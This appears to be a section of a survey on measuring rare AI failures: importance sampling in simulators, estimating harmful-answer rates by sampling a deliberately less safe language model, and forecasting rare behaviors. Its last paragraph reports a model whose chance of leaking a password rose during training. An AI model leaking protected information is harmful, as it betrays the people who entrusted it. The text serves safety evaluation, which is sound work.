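Testing the action and the policy separately often takes fewer episodes than testing them together. Suppose an evaluator forces the agent to take the shortcut 30,000 times without a disaster, then lets it choose freely for 3,000 episodes, and it never takes the shortcut. The evaluator can be at least 90% confident that the disaster rate per shortcut is below 1 in 10,000 and that the agent takes the shortcut in fewer than 1 in 1,000 episodes. Together, these limits put the agent's disaster rate below 1 in 10 million episodes. Establishing the same limit by testing the whole policy would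 take about 30 million episodes. The separate tests are valid only if the shortcut is the only route to disaster and the forced trials resemble the situations in which the agent would choose it.

### Making failures common enough to measure

Importance sampling in an adjustable simulator can reduce the number of test trials, just as it reduces the number of training episodes.

Xu, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Scalable Safety-Critical Policy Evaluation with Accelerated Rare Event Sampling*, treat everything random in the environment as the choices of an adversary. Their method, Accelerated Policy Evaluation (APE), learns the probability v(s) that an episode in state s will end in failure. As it learns, it scales the probability of each of the adversary's choices by v(s′)/v(s), the factor by which moving to the next state s′ multiplies the probability of failure. It uses weights to correct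 the estimate for these altered probabilities.

A version of APE for large state spaces was tested on a car turning left across traffic, with a true crash probability of 1.7 in a million. It settled on an estimate after about 1,000 episodes, whereas ordinary testing would need about 1.76 million episodes for a 95% chance of seeing even one crash. But the estimate was rough, with a standard deviation across five runs of 2.9 in a million, larger than the probability itself. In a lunar landing task with a failure rate of 1.3 in 1,000, ordinary sampling had a smaller overall error than APE in the reported results, so APE is most useful when failures are extremely rare.

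A testing method can produce many crashes and still estimate the crash probability badly. In the driving tests, another method produced more crashes than APE but estimated the crash probability at almost zero. Xu and colleagues suspect that it concentrated on only some of the ways to crash.

This can happen in a version of the shortcut where the disaster has two equally likely causes and the altered simulator produces only the first. To cover the second, the evaluator draws 10% of trials from the ordinary simulator. No weight can then exceed 10, so the variance is finite. But in 99.5% of evaluations with 1,000 trials, the second cause never appears and the estimate is only about half the true rate. In the others, a single failure from the second cause makes the estimate about a hundred times too high. Lorek, Nowak and colleagues (2026) warn in *Robust Importance Sampling for Rare Events via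 Constrained Gaussian Mixtures* that finite variance alone does not make an estimate stable when the number of samples is limited. They first search for the regions where failures occur, then fit the sampling distribution with a constraint that keeps the variance finite.

*Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (2026) describes a robot policy that fails in about 3.6 of every 10,000 attempts. Ordinary testing would need about 280,000 attempts to collect 100 failures, so the evaluation samples dangerous scenarios more often while leaving every scenario some chance of appearing. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) proposes an estimator with accuracy guarantees for a finite number of samples.

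These methods are useful when a disaster results from many small random events whose combined probability nobody can calculate directly. They would add nothing in the one-step shortcut case, where the failure probability is a single number in the simulator's code.

For a language model, the evaluator can alter the model instead. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sampled answers from a deliberately less safe version of a model and reweighted them to estimate how often the original would give a harmful answer. This took 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary testing. They could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples, whereas 500 ordinary samples would contain no harmful answer about 95% of the time. But even innocent rewording of a prompt could change the probability by several orders of magnitude,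 so a good estimate for one prompt is little help in predicting the probability for another.

### Forecasting failures that have not happened

Deployment can involve far more inputs than any evaluation. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, forecast the worst of these inputs from the riskiest ones in a small test. For each prompt they measure the probability p that the model produces the unwanted behavior, and convert it to a score:

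ψ = −log(−log p)

Among the highest scores, the logarithm of the fraction of prompts scoring above a given value falls roughly linearly as that value rises. Jones and colleagues fit a line to the top ten scores and extend it to the number of prompts expected in deployment.

One test compared forecasts made from 100 to 1,000 prompts with the highest risk among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. A simpler method, which fitted a normal distribution to all the scores, was too low 72% of the time. The first method's average error was still 1.7 orders of magnitude, so some of its forecasts were off by much more than a factor of ten.

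In Schwarzer and Niekum's tests, this kind of forecast was too low for all eleven language models. They separate the error into random noise, curvature in the tail, and the effect of rare kinds of input that the test happens to miss.

A test can easily miss such inputs. In their gridworld, about 0.15% of layouts contained many traps and the rest contained none. A test of 96 layouts included 0.15 trap layouts on average, while a deployment of 1,920 included about three. Scores from layouts without traps give little information about how the agent behaves around traps, and fitting a better curve to those scores would not fix that.

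An evaluator can't forecast failures by extrapolating from the shortcut's rewards, but can read the policy's probability of taking the shortcut in any state without waiting for a failure. In a task with many states, the evaluator could use the highest probabilities in a sample of states to forecast the highest in deployment, if the sample includes the kinds of state where the agent is most likely to take the shortcut.

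A model can become less safe even as its forecasts become more accurate. When Schwarzer and Niekum trained for accurate forecasts without a safeguard, the squared forecast error in their password game fell from 2.9 to 0.33, but the highest probability of leaking the password rose from about 0.11 to over 0.5. Their main method prevents this by ignoring any training signal that would raise a risk score.
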